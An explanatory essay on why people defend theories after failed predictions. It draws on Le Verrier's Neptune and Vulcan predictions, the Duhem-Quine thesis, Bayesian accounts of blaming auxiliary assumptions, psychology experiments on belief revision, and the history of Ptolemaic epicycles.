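# Why people defend elaborate theories after they fail: epicycles, motivated reasoning and sunk-cost belief

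## What can a person do when a theory's prediction fails?

When a theory leads people to expect one thing and they observe another, they can abandon the theory, or they can keep its central claims and revise something else, such as a measurement or a background assumption. Philosophers of science have long asked when such revisions are reasonable. Psychologists have asked why people make them, and whether wishes, past effort or intelligence make people hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. Popular writers often call the pieces added to a theory "epicycles", after the small circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the motions of the planets, each with its centre moving around a larger circle.

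Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation twice gave wrong positions for a planet, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to repair it the same way both times.

### Uranus and Neptune

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers learned that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard combined the old and new sightings to make a table of the planet's motion. No single orbit fitted both sets, and Uranus soon strayed from the orbit that fitted the newer ones. By the 1840s its predicted and observed positions differed by some 50 to 100 arcseconds, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016). Even 100 arcseconds is only about a twentieth of the apparent width of the full Moon, but astronomers of the time expected much greater accuracy.

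Astronomers considered several explanations for Uranus's deviations from its predicted orbit. Bouvard blamed errors in the old observations, but this became hard to maintain once new observations also failed to match the predictions. A comet might have struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single blow would have changed the orbit once, and the deviations kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive unseen moon fitted more than a century of data. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wondered whether the strength of gravity itself varied with distance. Few wanted to pursue that idea, since Newton's physics worked for tides, comets and cannonballs, as Levenson (2016) recounts in *What Ever Happened to Planet Vulcan*. Le Verrier, who took up the problem in 1845, wrote in an 1846 paper that changing the law of gravitation would be a "last resource", to be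 considered only after astronomers had examined every other cause and found that none could explain the deviations. Laskar (2017) quotes the paper in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*.

The remaining explanation was an undiscovered planet. Astronomers normally calculated how known bodies would disturb one another, but Le Verrier had to infer an unknown body from the disturbance it caused. Many answers fit the data, because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in. To narrow the choice, he assumed that the planet moved in the same plane as the others and lay about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, as a rule of thumb about planetary spacing suggested. On 1 June 1846 he gave a rough position, with an error of about ten degrees. On 31 August he gave a full orbit, a mass and an apparent diameter of 3.3 arcseconds,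 large enough for a good telescope to show a disc.

Le Verrier's letter reached Johann Gottfried Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, on 23 September 1846. Galle searched that night. He read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, and soon after midnight they found one that was not on it. It lay 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from where Le Verrier had predicted. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would.

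Neptune differed a good deal from the planet Le Verrier had predicted. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, but the true figure is 30. He predicted a period of 217 years instead of 165, and about twice the planet's real mass. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Le Verrier replied that he had made the planet a little too distant and a little too heavy, so the two errors offset each other, and that his method was most accurate for the planet's direction, which was what observers needed. Krajnović agrees with Le Verrier, because the predicted orbit was elongated and ran close to Neptune's real one around the time of the discovery.

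### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before Uranus, and he returned to it in the 1850s with a better theory of the Earth's motion. His best data were transits, Mercury's passages across the face of the Sun, which observers had timed carefully since 1697. He calculated that the other planets should turn Mercury's perihelion by about 527 arcseconds a century. The transits fitted his theory only when he added another 38, which brought the agreement to within a second. The extra 38 arcseconds a century would take more than nine thousand years to add up to one degree.

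Le Verrier published the result in September 1859 and again considered possible causes. Raising the mass of Venus by a tenth would have produced the extra motion in Mercury's orbit, but a heavier Venus would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis faster than observations allowed. He instead proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. He was puzzled that nobody had noticed such a planet crossing the Sun, so he also allowed for a swarm of smaller bodies, which would be much harder to see.

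In December 1859, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had watched a dark body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier arrived at his house unannounced, questioned him about his instruments and notes, and left satisfied. On 2 January 1860 he reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and the planet became known as Vulcan. Another French astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same time with a stronger telescope and had seen nothing.

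*Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions Ledger's 1879 list of real or supposed transits by unknown bodies between 1761 and 1865. Le Verrier revised Vulcan's orbit as new sightings reached him and announced dates for its next transits, but no planet appeared on those dates. Two experienced American observers reported seeing a planet during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave did not agree. After photographing the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, astronomers at the Lick Observatory in California declared the search closed.

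The anomaly had become better established. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb put it at almost 43 arcseconds in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. As a last resort, some astronomers tried changing Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury, but the same exponent gave wrong results for the other planets, as Berche and Medina (2024) explain in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*.

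On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that general relativity, his new theory of gravitation, added 43 arcseconds a century to the Newtonian figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers then measured the gap as 45, give or take 5, so relativity could account for it without an unseen planet. Later measurements agree more closely with the theory. Berche and Medina give a gap of 42.56 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of about one, and relativity predicts 42.98.

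### Core, auxiliary assumptions and rescues

Newton's laws of motion and gravitation form the "hard core" of his theory, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for the central claims that a theory's holders protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that the core alone does not predict what the night sky will look like. An astronomer must also assume which bodies there are, along with their masses, positions and speeds. These are auxiliary assumptions, the additional assumptions needed to get a testable prediction from the core. A failed prediction shows that the core or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but not which.

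A rescue changes an auxiliary assumption after a failed prediction but keeps the theory's core. The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were rescues, because they changed the list of bodies and left the law of gravitation alone. Bouvard's doubts about the old sightings and the idea of a heavier Venus were also rescues. Hall's new exponent was not a rescue, because it altered the core, and Einstein replaced the core.

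In 1859 nobody could have told from the form of Le Verrier's two proposals, Neptune and Vulcan, that one would succeed and the other fail. He had used the same mathematics to defend the same law, and each time he had first worked through the rival explanations and given reasons against them. If anything, the record favoured Vulcan, because the method had already found Neptune. But a planet large enough to shift Mercury's perihelion should have been conspicuous, whereas Neptune was faint and remote, so nobody had to explain why it had gone unnoticed. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion (2022)* puts the necessary mass at 1.6 times Mercury's own, which would have made the planet easy to see, perhaps since antiquity. Le Verrier recognised this problem, which is why he proposed a swarm of small bodies.

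Both rescues could also be checked. Le Verrier told observers where to point a telescope in 1846, and Vulcan should have been visible during eclipses and when it crossed the Sun. People most often object to rescues on the grounds that they are ad hoc. A rescue is ad hoc when someone makes it only to remove a failure, and it has no independent support and no new testable consequence. It would have been ad hoc to say that Uranus simply tends to wander by the recorded amounts. Neither of Le Verrier's planets was ad hoc, but Vulcan did not exist, so a rescue can be respectable and still be false. The swarm came nearer to being ad hoc, because it included a reason why nobody should expect to see anything. Le Verrier's repeated revisions of Vulcan's orbit are harder to classify, because each gave observers new dates to check, but the planet never appeared on any of them. Lakatos later proposed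 standards for judging a series of changes like that.

A person can also keep a theory's core without being able to explain the failed prediction. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an early draft of his theory and got 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed. They looked for the rest in other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, but could not find it. Einstein kept quiet about the number and continued with the draft theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call this "perfectly rational" because a prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, while a shortfall was only a disappointment. In November 1915, when he had a better theory, Einstein listed the same 18 arcseconds among his reasons for dropping the old one.

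### Motivated reasoning and sunk cost

None of this yet involves bad faith or bias. The suspicion that it often does rests on two ideas from the study of judgement.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. A person doing it may weigh real evidence and give real arguments, but they search harder for reasons that support that conclusion, or accept weaker ones. Le Verrier's quick acceptance of Lescarbault's sighting might be an example, though an astronomer with nothing at stake might also have believed Lescarbault, knowing that Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune.

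A sunk cost is time, money, effort or reputation that a person has already spent and cannot recover. It is the same whatever the person does next, so on the usual view it should not affect their next choice. In sunk-cost belief, a person holds on to a belief because of what they have already put into it.

### Three claims about failed theories

A common view combines these ideas. It holds that people "rationalise harder" when a theory they cherish fails, and that they do so more when the theory is more intricate or they are cleverer. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

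One claim is that people believe a theory more strongly after its prediction fails. This is a much stronger claim than that they keep believing it. Le Verrier kept Newton's law after he found the anomaly in Mercury's motion, but nothing in the episode shows that he became more confident of it. A person can also defend a theory in public while privately trusting it less. To test the claim, a researcher has to know how strongly people believed the theory before and after the failure.

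A more elaborate theory may also be harder to give up after a failed prediction, for two possible reasons. It has more auxiliary assumptions, so it offers more places to make a change. It has also usually taken somebody more work, which would bring in sunk cost. But complexity and effort don't always go together. A student who learns Newtonian astronomy from a textbook gets an elaborate theory with little effort, and someone may spend decades on a very simple idea. A fair test would vary the theory's complexity and the effort behind it separately.

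The remaining claim is that greater ability makes the problem worse, because able people are better at inventing ways to rescue a theory and arguing for them. Le Verrier's career could equally illustrate this or the opposite. Few people alive at the time could have argued for Vulcan as well as he did, but the same ability let him isolate an error of 38 arcseconds a century in the theory he was defending, and he published it.

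## Why can almost any theory be rescued?

A failed prediction never logically requires anyone to give up a theory's core. An astronomer predicts the position of Uranus from the core together with auxiliary assumptions. If Uranus turns up somewhere else, at least one of those claims is false, but the astronomer can't tell which from the failure alone. With ten auxiliary assumptions there are eleven claims, each either true or false, which makes 2,048 possible combinations. The failed prediction rules out only the combination in which all eleven are true. The core is still true in 1,023 of the remaining 2,047.

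### The Duhem-Quine thesis

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist always tests a whole group of hypotheses, so when the result disagrees with the prediction, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. He compared human knowledge to a field of force that touches experience only at its edges, so that a conflict at the edge leaves much choice about what to adjust inside. The psychologist Gershman (2018) quotes both passages in *How to never be wrong*. Philosophers call the shared idea the Duhem-Quine thesis.

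The thesis has a modest version and a bold one. In the modest version, a person can always blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction. This removes the wrong prediction but doesn't explain the observation. An astronomer who denied that there were just seven planets could stop deriving the wrong position for Uranus, but Le Verrier still had to work out where an eighth planet would have to be to give the right one. In the bold version, there is always some replacement assumption that, together with the core, implies what people observed. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disputed this in the 1960s. Logic guarantees only trivial replacements, such as "if Newton's law is true, then Uranus moves as astronomers have seen it move". Whether a replacement with real content exists depends on the case.

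Scientists can also narrow the choice by testing an auxiliary assumption separately. In the 1920s the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on the particles that materials give off under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which indicated particles, and Rutherford's assistants did not. When Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick checked Pettersson's assistants, they reported flashes at the same rate even when the apparatus could not have been producing particles, so the assumption that they were counting reliably was wrong.

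In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Mayo argues that scientists often solve Duhem's problem this way, and that their degrees of belief in the theory have little to do with it. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly defends Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute theories, on the grounds that auxiliary assumptions have their own records of passing or failing tests, which scientists can consult when deciding what to blame for a failed prediction.

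A separate test is not always possible, however. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon in 1610, few other telescopes were good enough to show them, so his critics could not easily check whether the instrument was trustworthy. People in that position have to judge how much to blame the theory and how much the instrument.

### How to divide the blame

Bayesian accounts treat beliefs as probabilities that people revise by a fixed rule, Bayes's theorem, when new evidence arrives. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

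The Bayesian philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach use William Prout's nineteenth-century theory of atomic weights to illustrate how a theory can be rescued. Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83, which is not close to a whole number. They could reject either Prout's theory or the assumption that their methods and samples were good enough to test it.

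Suppose a chemist gives Prout's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption a prior of 0.6, and regards the two as independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the other. Multiplying gives the probability of each combination of true and false. The measurement rules out the combination in which both are true, and the chemist scales up the other three so that they add up to 1.

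| Core | Auxiliary assumption | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The chemist's confidence in the core drops from 0.90 to 0.78, while their confidence in the auxiliary assumption drops from 0.60 to 0.13. They blame both, but mostly the auxiliary assumption, which they trusted less to begin with.

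Writing *t* for the prior of the core and *a* for the prior of the auxiliary assumption, the core's posterior after a failure is

*t*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ta*).

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A failure multiplies the core's odds by (1 − *a*), so the more certain the auxiliary assumption was, the more the failure lowers the core's odds. In the example, the odds start at 9 to 1, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 3.6 to 1, a probability of 0.78.

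The philosopher Michael Strevens published this solution in 2001. His general formula allows the core and the auxiliary assumption to depend on each other, by replacing *a* with the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the core is true. Both versions assume that the core and the auxiliary assumption together rule out the observed result, and that the result affects the core only by showing that the two are not both true.

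Strevens wanted to replace an older Bayesian solution that Jon Dorling introduced in 1979 and Howson and Urbach applied to Prout. In this approach, the chemist also estimates how probable the exact result, 35.83, would be under each of the remaining combinations. Howson and Urbach chose 0.02 if Prout was right and the methods were bad, and 0.01 if Prout was wrong. With the same priors as above, the probability of Prout's theory then falls to 0.88 instead of 0.78, only because they made the result twice as probable if he was right. Strevens objected that this begs the question against anyone who doubts that blame can be divided, since choosing these estimates already requires a view of how the result bears on each part.

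Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem, because his second assumption is far stronger than it looks. It requires the observed result to be as probable when the core is false as when the core is true and the auxiliary assumption is false. Mercury's orbit clearly failed this condition after 1915, because general relativity implied an extra 43 arcseconds a century, while Newton's law together with some unknown body was compatible with almost any figure. If the result was, say, ten times as probable with Newton's core false, the odds on that core fall by a further factor of ten. A core with a probability of 0.90, paired with an auxiliary assumption at 0.6, would then drop to 0.26.

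According to Gershman, Strevens thought such cases were probably rare. But they arise whenever a rival theory predicts the anomaly precisely, so they are not rare in the disputes people most want to settle. Strevens's formula still shows how much credibility a core theory should lose from the failure alone, before considering whether a rival explains it better.

### Repeated failures and elaborate theories

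Under the formula, a person can blame an auxiliary assumption once or twice without much loss to the core, but the losses accumulate. Suppose the core starts at a probability of 0.90 and each new prediction needs a new auxiliary assumption with a prior of 0.6. The core's probability falls to 0.78 after one failure, 0.59 after two, 0.37 after three and 0.19 after four. Each rescue could be sensible on its own, but a person who has made all four should think the theory probably false.

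The more auxiliary assumptions a prediction depends on, the less its failure counts against the core of the theory. If a prediction depends on the core and one auxiliary assumption with a prior of 0.9, a single failure lowers the core's probability from 0.90 to 0.47. If it depends on ten such assumptions, all independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A failure then multiplies the core's odds by 0.65, which lowers its probability only to 0.85. The drop is smaller because at least one of the ten assumptions was likely to be false anyway.

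An elaborate theory is easier to defend in one respect, because its extra assumptions protect the core from failures. But they also weaken the support that the core gets from successes. Suppose that the prediction is certain to come true if the core and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, and has a 0.5 chance otherwise. With one auxiliary assumption that has a 0.9 chance of being true, the prediction's chance is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95 if the core is true and 0.5 if it is false. A success multiplies the core's odds by the ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.9. With ten such assumptions, independent of one another, the chance under a true core falls to about 0.67 and the ratio to about 1.35.

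| | One auxiliary assumption | Ten auxiliary assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that all are true | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| A failure multiplies the core's odds by | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| A success multiplies them by | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Core after a failure, starting from 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Core after a success, starting from 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

This trade gives no expected gain, because in both columns the core's average posterior, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is exactly its prior of 0.90.

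Defenders go wrong when they give a theory full credit for its successes but excuse its failures. After a success, the defender treats the prediction as a clean test and multiplies the odds that the core is true by 1.9. After a failure, they remember nine further things that might have gone wrong and multiply the odds by 0.65. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 1.24. Even if the core is false, half of its predictions will come true by chance, so this person keeps gaining confidence. After ten successes and ten failures, their probability for the core has risen from 0.90 to 0.99. Someone who counted all ten auxiliary assumptions every time would have ended at 0.71.

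*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) suggests that people can fall into something like this without any wish to defend a theory. Participants in the experiment had to judge an unknown state of the world. They saw a signal, two conflicting models of how it had arisen, and what each model implied about the state. A Bayesian would give each model some weight, according to how well it predicted the signal, but only 8% of the reported beliefs matched that rule. The most common rule, which accounted for a third of the reported beliefs, was to adopt the model that best fitted the signal and ignore the other.

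A made-up case shows how this rule can mislead. Suppose a machine has a light that flashes red or blue, and a person thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the machine is working. On the first model, a working machine flashes red 90% of the time and a broken one 60%. The second model is the same with the colours swapped. If the light is red, the first model fits better, and it raises the probability that the machine is working to 0.6. If the light is blue, the second model fits better and also raises it to 0.6. The person becomes more confident that the machine is working whichever colour appears, though a Bayesian who thought the two models equally likely would have stayed at 0.5.

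Aina and Schneider repeated some pairs of models so that the same participant saw both possible signals. In half of these cases, the participant's belief moved in the same direction after either signal, which can't happen under Bayesian updating. Picking the best-fitting model was still the most common rule when the experimenters added a third model that gave the correct Bayesian answer. The participants had no stake in the outcome and no prior attachment to either model. But the experimenters supplied the models, whereas a person defending a theory usually has to think of the excuse.

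### Gershman's defence of stubborn beliefs

Gershman uses Strevens's formula to argue that much everyday stubbornness may be rational. Psychologists often attribute resistance to contrary evidence to motivated reasoning, but a person who is confident in a theory's core and less sure of its auxiliary assumptions should keep the core after a failed prediction, whether or not they want to be right.

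For this to work, the person must also expect that, if the original auxiliary assumption is false, another one will account for the observation. Gershman proposes that people expect this because they tend to assume that only a few causes are at work in any situation and that a cause reliably produces its effect. When something surprising happens, a person who assumes this discards every explanation that would have made it unlikely, so whatever remains fits the observation very closely. To an outsider it may look like an excuse made up to fit the observation, but the person could have reached it by ordinary inference.

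There is some evidence for both habits. When four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, they inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that it was unreliable. When adults had to suggest rules for sets of numbers up to 1,000, 83% of their rules were narrow, covering a fifth of the range or less, as the prime numbers do. The preference for few causes is less certain, because at least one study of how people judge causes found only the preference for reliable ones.

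Children defend theories much as Le Verrier did. Some children who believe that every block balances at its middle see an unevenly weighted block fall off and conclude that such blocks can't balance at all. When middle-school pupils who expected a heavier block to fall faster saw two blocks land together, some decided that the difference had been too small to see, and others decided that the teacher was wrong about the weights.

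Gershman defines an ad hoc hypothesis as one that has a low prior probability but makes the observation highly probable. This definition is convenient for the mathematics, but it counts the proposal that Neptune existed as ad hoc, even though astronomers could test it. It distinguishes that proposal from an excuse invented to save a theory only by their prior probabilities.

Gershman and three colleagues tested part of the account in 2018 by controlling the auxiliary assumption. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines, each of which yielded gold or rocks at a fixed rate. In one version, the experimenters said that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, so gold might not have come from the mine, while rocks had to be genuine. In the other, a bandit sometimes left rocks, so rocks were the doubtful result. Participants learned more from rocks in the tycoon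 version than in the bandit version, as the Bayesian account predicts. They also generally learned more from good news than from bad, which the account doesn't require.

The evidence for Gershman's wider argument is weaker than this experiment. He acknowledges that motivated reasoning could also explain many of his examples, and that he has shown only that a perfectly rational person might behave this way. When researchers measured people's priors and the strength of the evidence beforehand, they typically found that people use both but give one or the other too much weight. When Gershman wrote, nobody had systematically made such measurements for auxiliary assumptions.

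### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories often need a growing number of auxiliary assumptions. In Gershman's example, Holocaust deniers have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they must explain why immigration records don't show it, and if they say the records are false, they must explain who falsified them and why. Each added assumption explains an awkward fact but makes the whole theory less probable.

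In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, the philosophers Poth and Dolega (2022) apply Strevens's formula to such beliefs and argue that people who dismiss contrary evidence are not necessarily reasoning badly. Their example is someone who thinks Princess Diana is still alive. Photographs of her funeral count against this belief only if the press is trustworthy, so a person who doubts the press enough can reject the photographs and keep the belief without breaking any rule of probability.

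The same move has sometimes led to the truth. After the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, the Nixon administration denied any involvement. People who suspected a conspiracy assumed that officials were covering it up, and President Nixon's tape recordings later proved them right. Strevens calls a successful rescue of this kind "glorious" and describes a rescue as "desperate" when it keeps the core by discarding an auxiliary assumption that had better support.

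Poth and Dolega's possible example of a desperate rescue involves the belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic so that vaccines could implant microchips in people. Shown a photograph of Gates receiving a vaccine, a believer might answer that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water. By Strevens's formula, a believer who started out 90% confident in the conspiracy and 95% sure that the injection was genuine should fall to 31% confidence in the conspiracy. An equally convinced believer who was only 50% sure that the injection was genuine should fall only to 82%.

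So the formula alone can't identify a desperate rescue, because a person who starts with strange enough priors can follow it correctly and still believe. Poth and Dolega reply that priors should reflect a claim's track record, and the claim about Gates has very little support. They add that the core must lose some probability at every failure, even when an auxiliary assumption loses more, so a theory that keeps failing must eventually become improbable. They argue that such beliefs are irrational because the people who hold them fail to settle, over time, on a stable set of well-supported claims.

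Their conclusion depends on each failure involving a different auxiliary assumption, as in the sequence from 0.90 to 0.19. It doesn't hold when a believer blames the same assumption every time. Once a person has accepted that "Diana is alive" and "the press is honest" are not both true, a second press report of her death rules out nothing further. On Strevens's assumptions, a believer with an all-purpose excuse, such as a press that always lies, therefore loses confidence in the core only after the first failure, however many similar reports follow.

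However, a person who keeps the core of the theory by giving up their trust in the press also can't count press reports in its favour. They can't consistently dismiss the funeral photographs as fakes and then treat a newspaper picture of a woman resembling Diana as proof. This inconsistency is easier to detect than an unreasonable prior, since an observer only needs to see how the person treats the same source on different occasions.

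### How often people invent auxiliary assumptions

Psychologists have only recently begun to measure how often people respond to conflicting information in this way. In two experiments described in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) gave people a report, then information that conflicted with it, and asked them to explain the conflict.

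The first experiment extended an older study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W., supposedly written by a psychologist using tests of uncertain validity. Tom was intelligent and orderly, liked science fiction and had little sympathy for others. Participants ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children. They could explain this by doubting the sketch, which the experimenters had practically invited them to do, or by inventing something that reconciled the sketch with his choice. One participant supposed that Tom had a difficult childhood and wanted to help other children.

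The researchers added a story about a social situation and one about a physical event, and analyzed 119 people's answers to all three stories. For the Tom W. story, people invented an auxiliary assumption in 75% of answers and blamed the sketch in only 8%. For the social story, they invented one in 47% and blamed the original report in 42%. For the physical story, they blamed the report more often (60%) than they invented an assumption (35%). Across all three stories, people invented an auxiliary assumption in 52% of answers.

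In the second experiment the researchers described the sources, so that participants could side with the more credible one. For example, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption, and a respected news organisation then published detailed evidence against the accusation. Participants still invented an auxiliary assumption in 27% of cases. The rate was highest, at 38%, when a credible report contradicted a dubious one, even though siding with the second source should have been easiest then. But only 29 people took part, and the rates did not differ reliably between the combinations of sources.

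These figures show that people often invent auxiliary assumptions even when they have nothing to protect, because no participant had any reason to care about Tom W. They don't show that doing so is a mistake, since a fairly cold, orderly person can end up teaching disabled children. The instruction to explain how the two pieces of information were related may also have encouraged people to invent a link.

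The results also give Strevens's formula only mixed support. It implies that people should give up an initial view less readily when they hold it more firmly, but how participants had ranked the true outcome had no clear overall effect on whether they blamed the report. People who had thought the true outcome more likely blamed the report more often only in the physical story, compared with the Tom W. story.

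Other work points to the appeal of explanations themselves. In three user studies in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), people consistently preferred to resolve contradictions the way an explanation suggested, even where standard theories of belief change recommend otherwise. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025), in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, argue that resisting change is a sensible compromise between accuracy, coherence and mental effort. Because beliefs depend on one another, revising a central one means reworking many others, so people adjust the less important ones first. That may well describe someone who has held a theory for years, but it fits the Tom W. answers less well, because the participants had known about him for only a few minutes and had little to rework.

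## Did astronomers really pile up epicycles?

People call additions to a failing theory "epicycles" because of a story about medieval astronomy. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria explained the motions of the planets with circles around the Earth. According to the story, as observations improved, his successors corrected each new error by adding another circle, until the system became so unwieldy that Nicolaus Copernicus was able to replace it in 1543.

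Historians have found almost no evidence that astronomers piled up epicycles, but the metaphor has a sound mathematical basis. Enough circles can reproduce nearly any motion, so finding a set that fits a planet's motion is weak evidence that the planet really moves that way.

### Ptolemy's model of a planet

A planet usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but from time to time it slows, moves backwards for a while and then goes forward again. Ptolemy's main treatise, the *Almagest*, reproduces this by having the planet travel around a small circle, the epicycle, while a larger circle, the deferent, carries the epicycle around the Earth. On the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, the planet moves in the opposite direction to the deferent, fast enough that it appears to reverse.

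If the planets went around the Sun in perfect circles at constant speeds, two circles per planet would give exactly the right directions, as Rushkin (2015) explains in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*. Seen from the Earth, a planet's motion combines its own motion around the Sun with the Earth's motion in reverse. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the deferent corresponds to the planet's orbit and the epicycle to the Earth's. For Mercury and Venus, the two are reversed. Ptolemy could measure only directions, so he knew the size of each epicycle relative to its deferent but not the actual distances. His ratio for Mars implies that it is 1.519 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the modern value is 1.524.

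Real orbits are slightly elongated, with the Sun off to one side, and planets move faster when they are closer to it. Ptolemy allowed for this by placing the Earth a little away from the centre of the deferent and making the epicycle's centre move at a speed that looks constant only from a third point, the equant. The equant is as far from the deferent's centre as the Earth is, on the opposite side.

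Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, compared these steps for Mars, using an equivalent Sun-centred model. A plain centred circle puts Mars as much as 30 degrees from its true position in the sky. Moving the circle off centre reduces the largest error to 15 degrees, and adding the equant reduces it to half a degree. Ptolemy's observations were accurate only to about one degree, so on these figures he could not have detected the remaining error.

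Lyra's comparison shows what the geometry can do with the right sizes and speeds, but Ptolemy did not always have them. The physicist R. R. Newton, in *The Strange Case of Claudius Ptolemy*, disputed the common view that Ptolemy's theories were as accurate as naked-eye observation allowed. Ptolemy's model of the Moon plainly failed on distance. It gave good directions, but implied that the Moon's distance from the Earth varied by almost a factor of two, so the Moon should sometimes have looked nearly twice as wide as at other times.

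### The eighty circles

In the best-known version of the story, astronomers before Copernicus needed 80 circles and he needed only 34. In 1970 the historian Robert Palter named this the "80-34 syndrome" and traced it to Arthur Berry's 1898 history of astronomy. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave a higher count, with 40 to 60 epicycles for each planet by the time of Alfonso X of Castile, the thirteenth-century king whose scholars produced the Alfonsine Tables for calculating planetary positions. Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that astronomy's complexity had been growing far faster than its accuracy.

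The astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich tested this by calculation in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975). He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables and found that they used Ptolemy's original model, with an off-centre circle, an equant and a single epicycle for each outer planet, and almost all of his numerical values. Gingerich then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries and compared them with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century. They agreed so closely that Stoeffler must have used the same model. He had every reason to use a better version with extra circles if one had existed.

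Medieval astronomers also had little basis for adding circles, since hardly any observations survive from before 1450. In 1464 the German astronomer Regiomontanus criticised an older textbook, and his arguments suggested to Gingerich that astronomers were only just able to understand Ptolemy again and could not yet improve on him.

The figure of 34 does come from Copernicus. In the *Commentariolus*, an early outline of his theory, he counted seven circles for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, as *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* reports. He changed the arrangement in his main book, *De revolutionibus* (1543), and there is no agreed total for it. Gingerich counted only the circles that produce motion along the zodiac, and found 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions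 from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, gives 43 circular motions for Ptolemy's whole system, but adds that Copernicus had to go beyond his original 34. The totals depend on which motions one includes, and none gives a single planet anywhere near 40.

Copernicus put epicycles on epicycles. He objected to the equant because it broke the ancient rule that heavenly motions are uniform and circular, and he used additional small circles in its place. He also gave the Moon a second epicycle on top of the first, to correct the false variation in its distance in Ptolemy's model. Ptolemy never used more than one level, according to Fitzpatrick's *A Modern Almagest*, which reconstructs Ptolemy's system in modern mathematics and rates it as more accurate than Copernicus's.

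Gingerich compared almanacs and found no great gain in accuracy either. Errors in the position of Mars reached about five degrees both in almanacs based on the Alfonsine Tables and in those based on Copernicus. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both with his own observations and usually found Copernicus closer, but in December 1586 the older tables gave a clearly better position for Jupiter.

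Copernicus offered a connection between the planets. In Ptolemy's system, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all turn once a year in step with the Sun, for no apparent reason. If the Earth moves, those three epicycles are reflections of its yearly orbit. The relative sizes of all the orbits then follow from the observations, whereas Ptolemy could enlarge or shrink each planet's circles independently. Gingerich concluded that this unity, rather than a crisis in prediction, moved Copernicus. Griffiths later reopened the argument between Gingerich and Kuhn in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution*.

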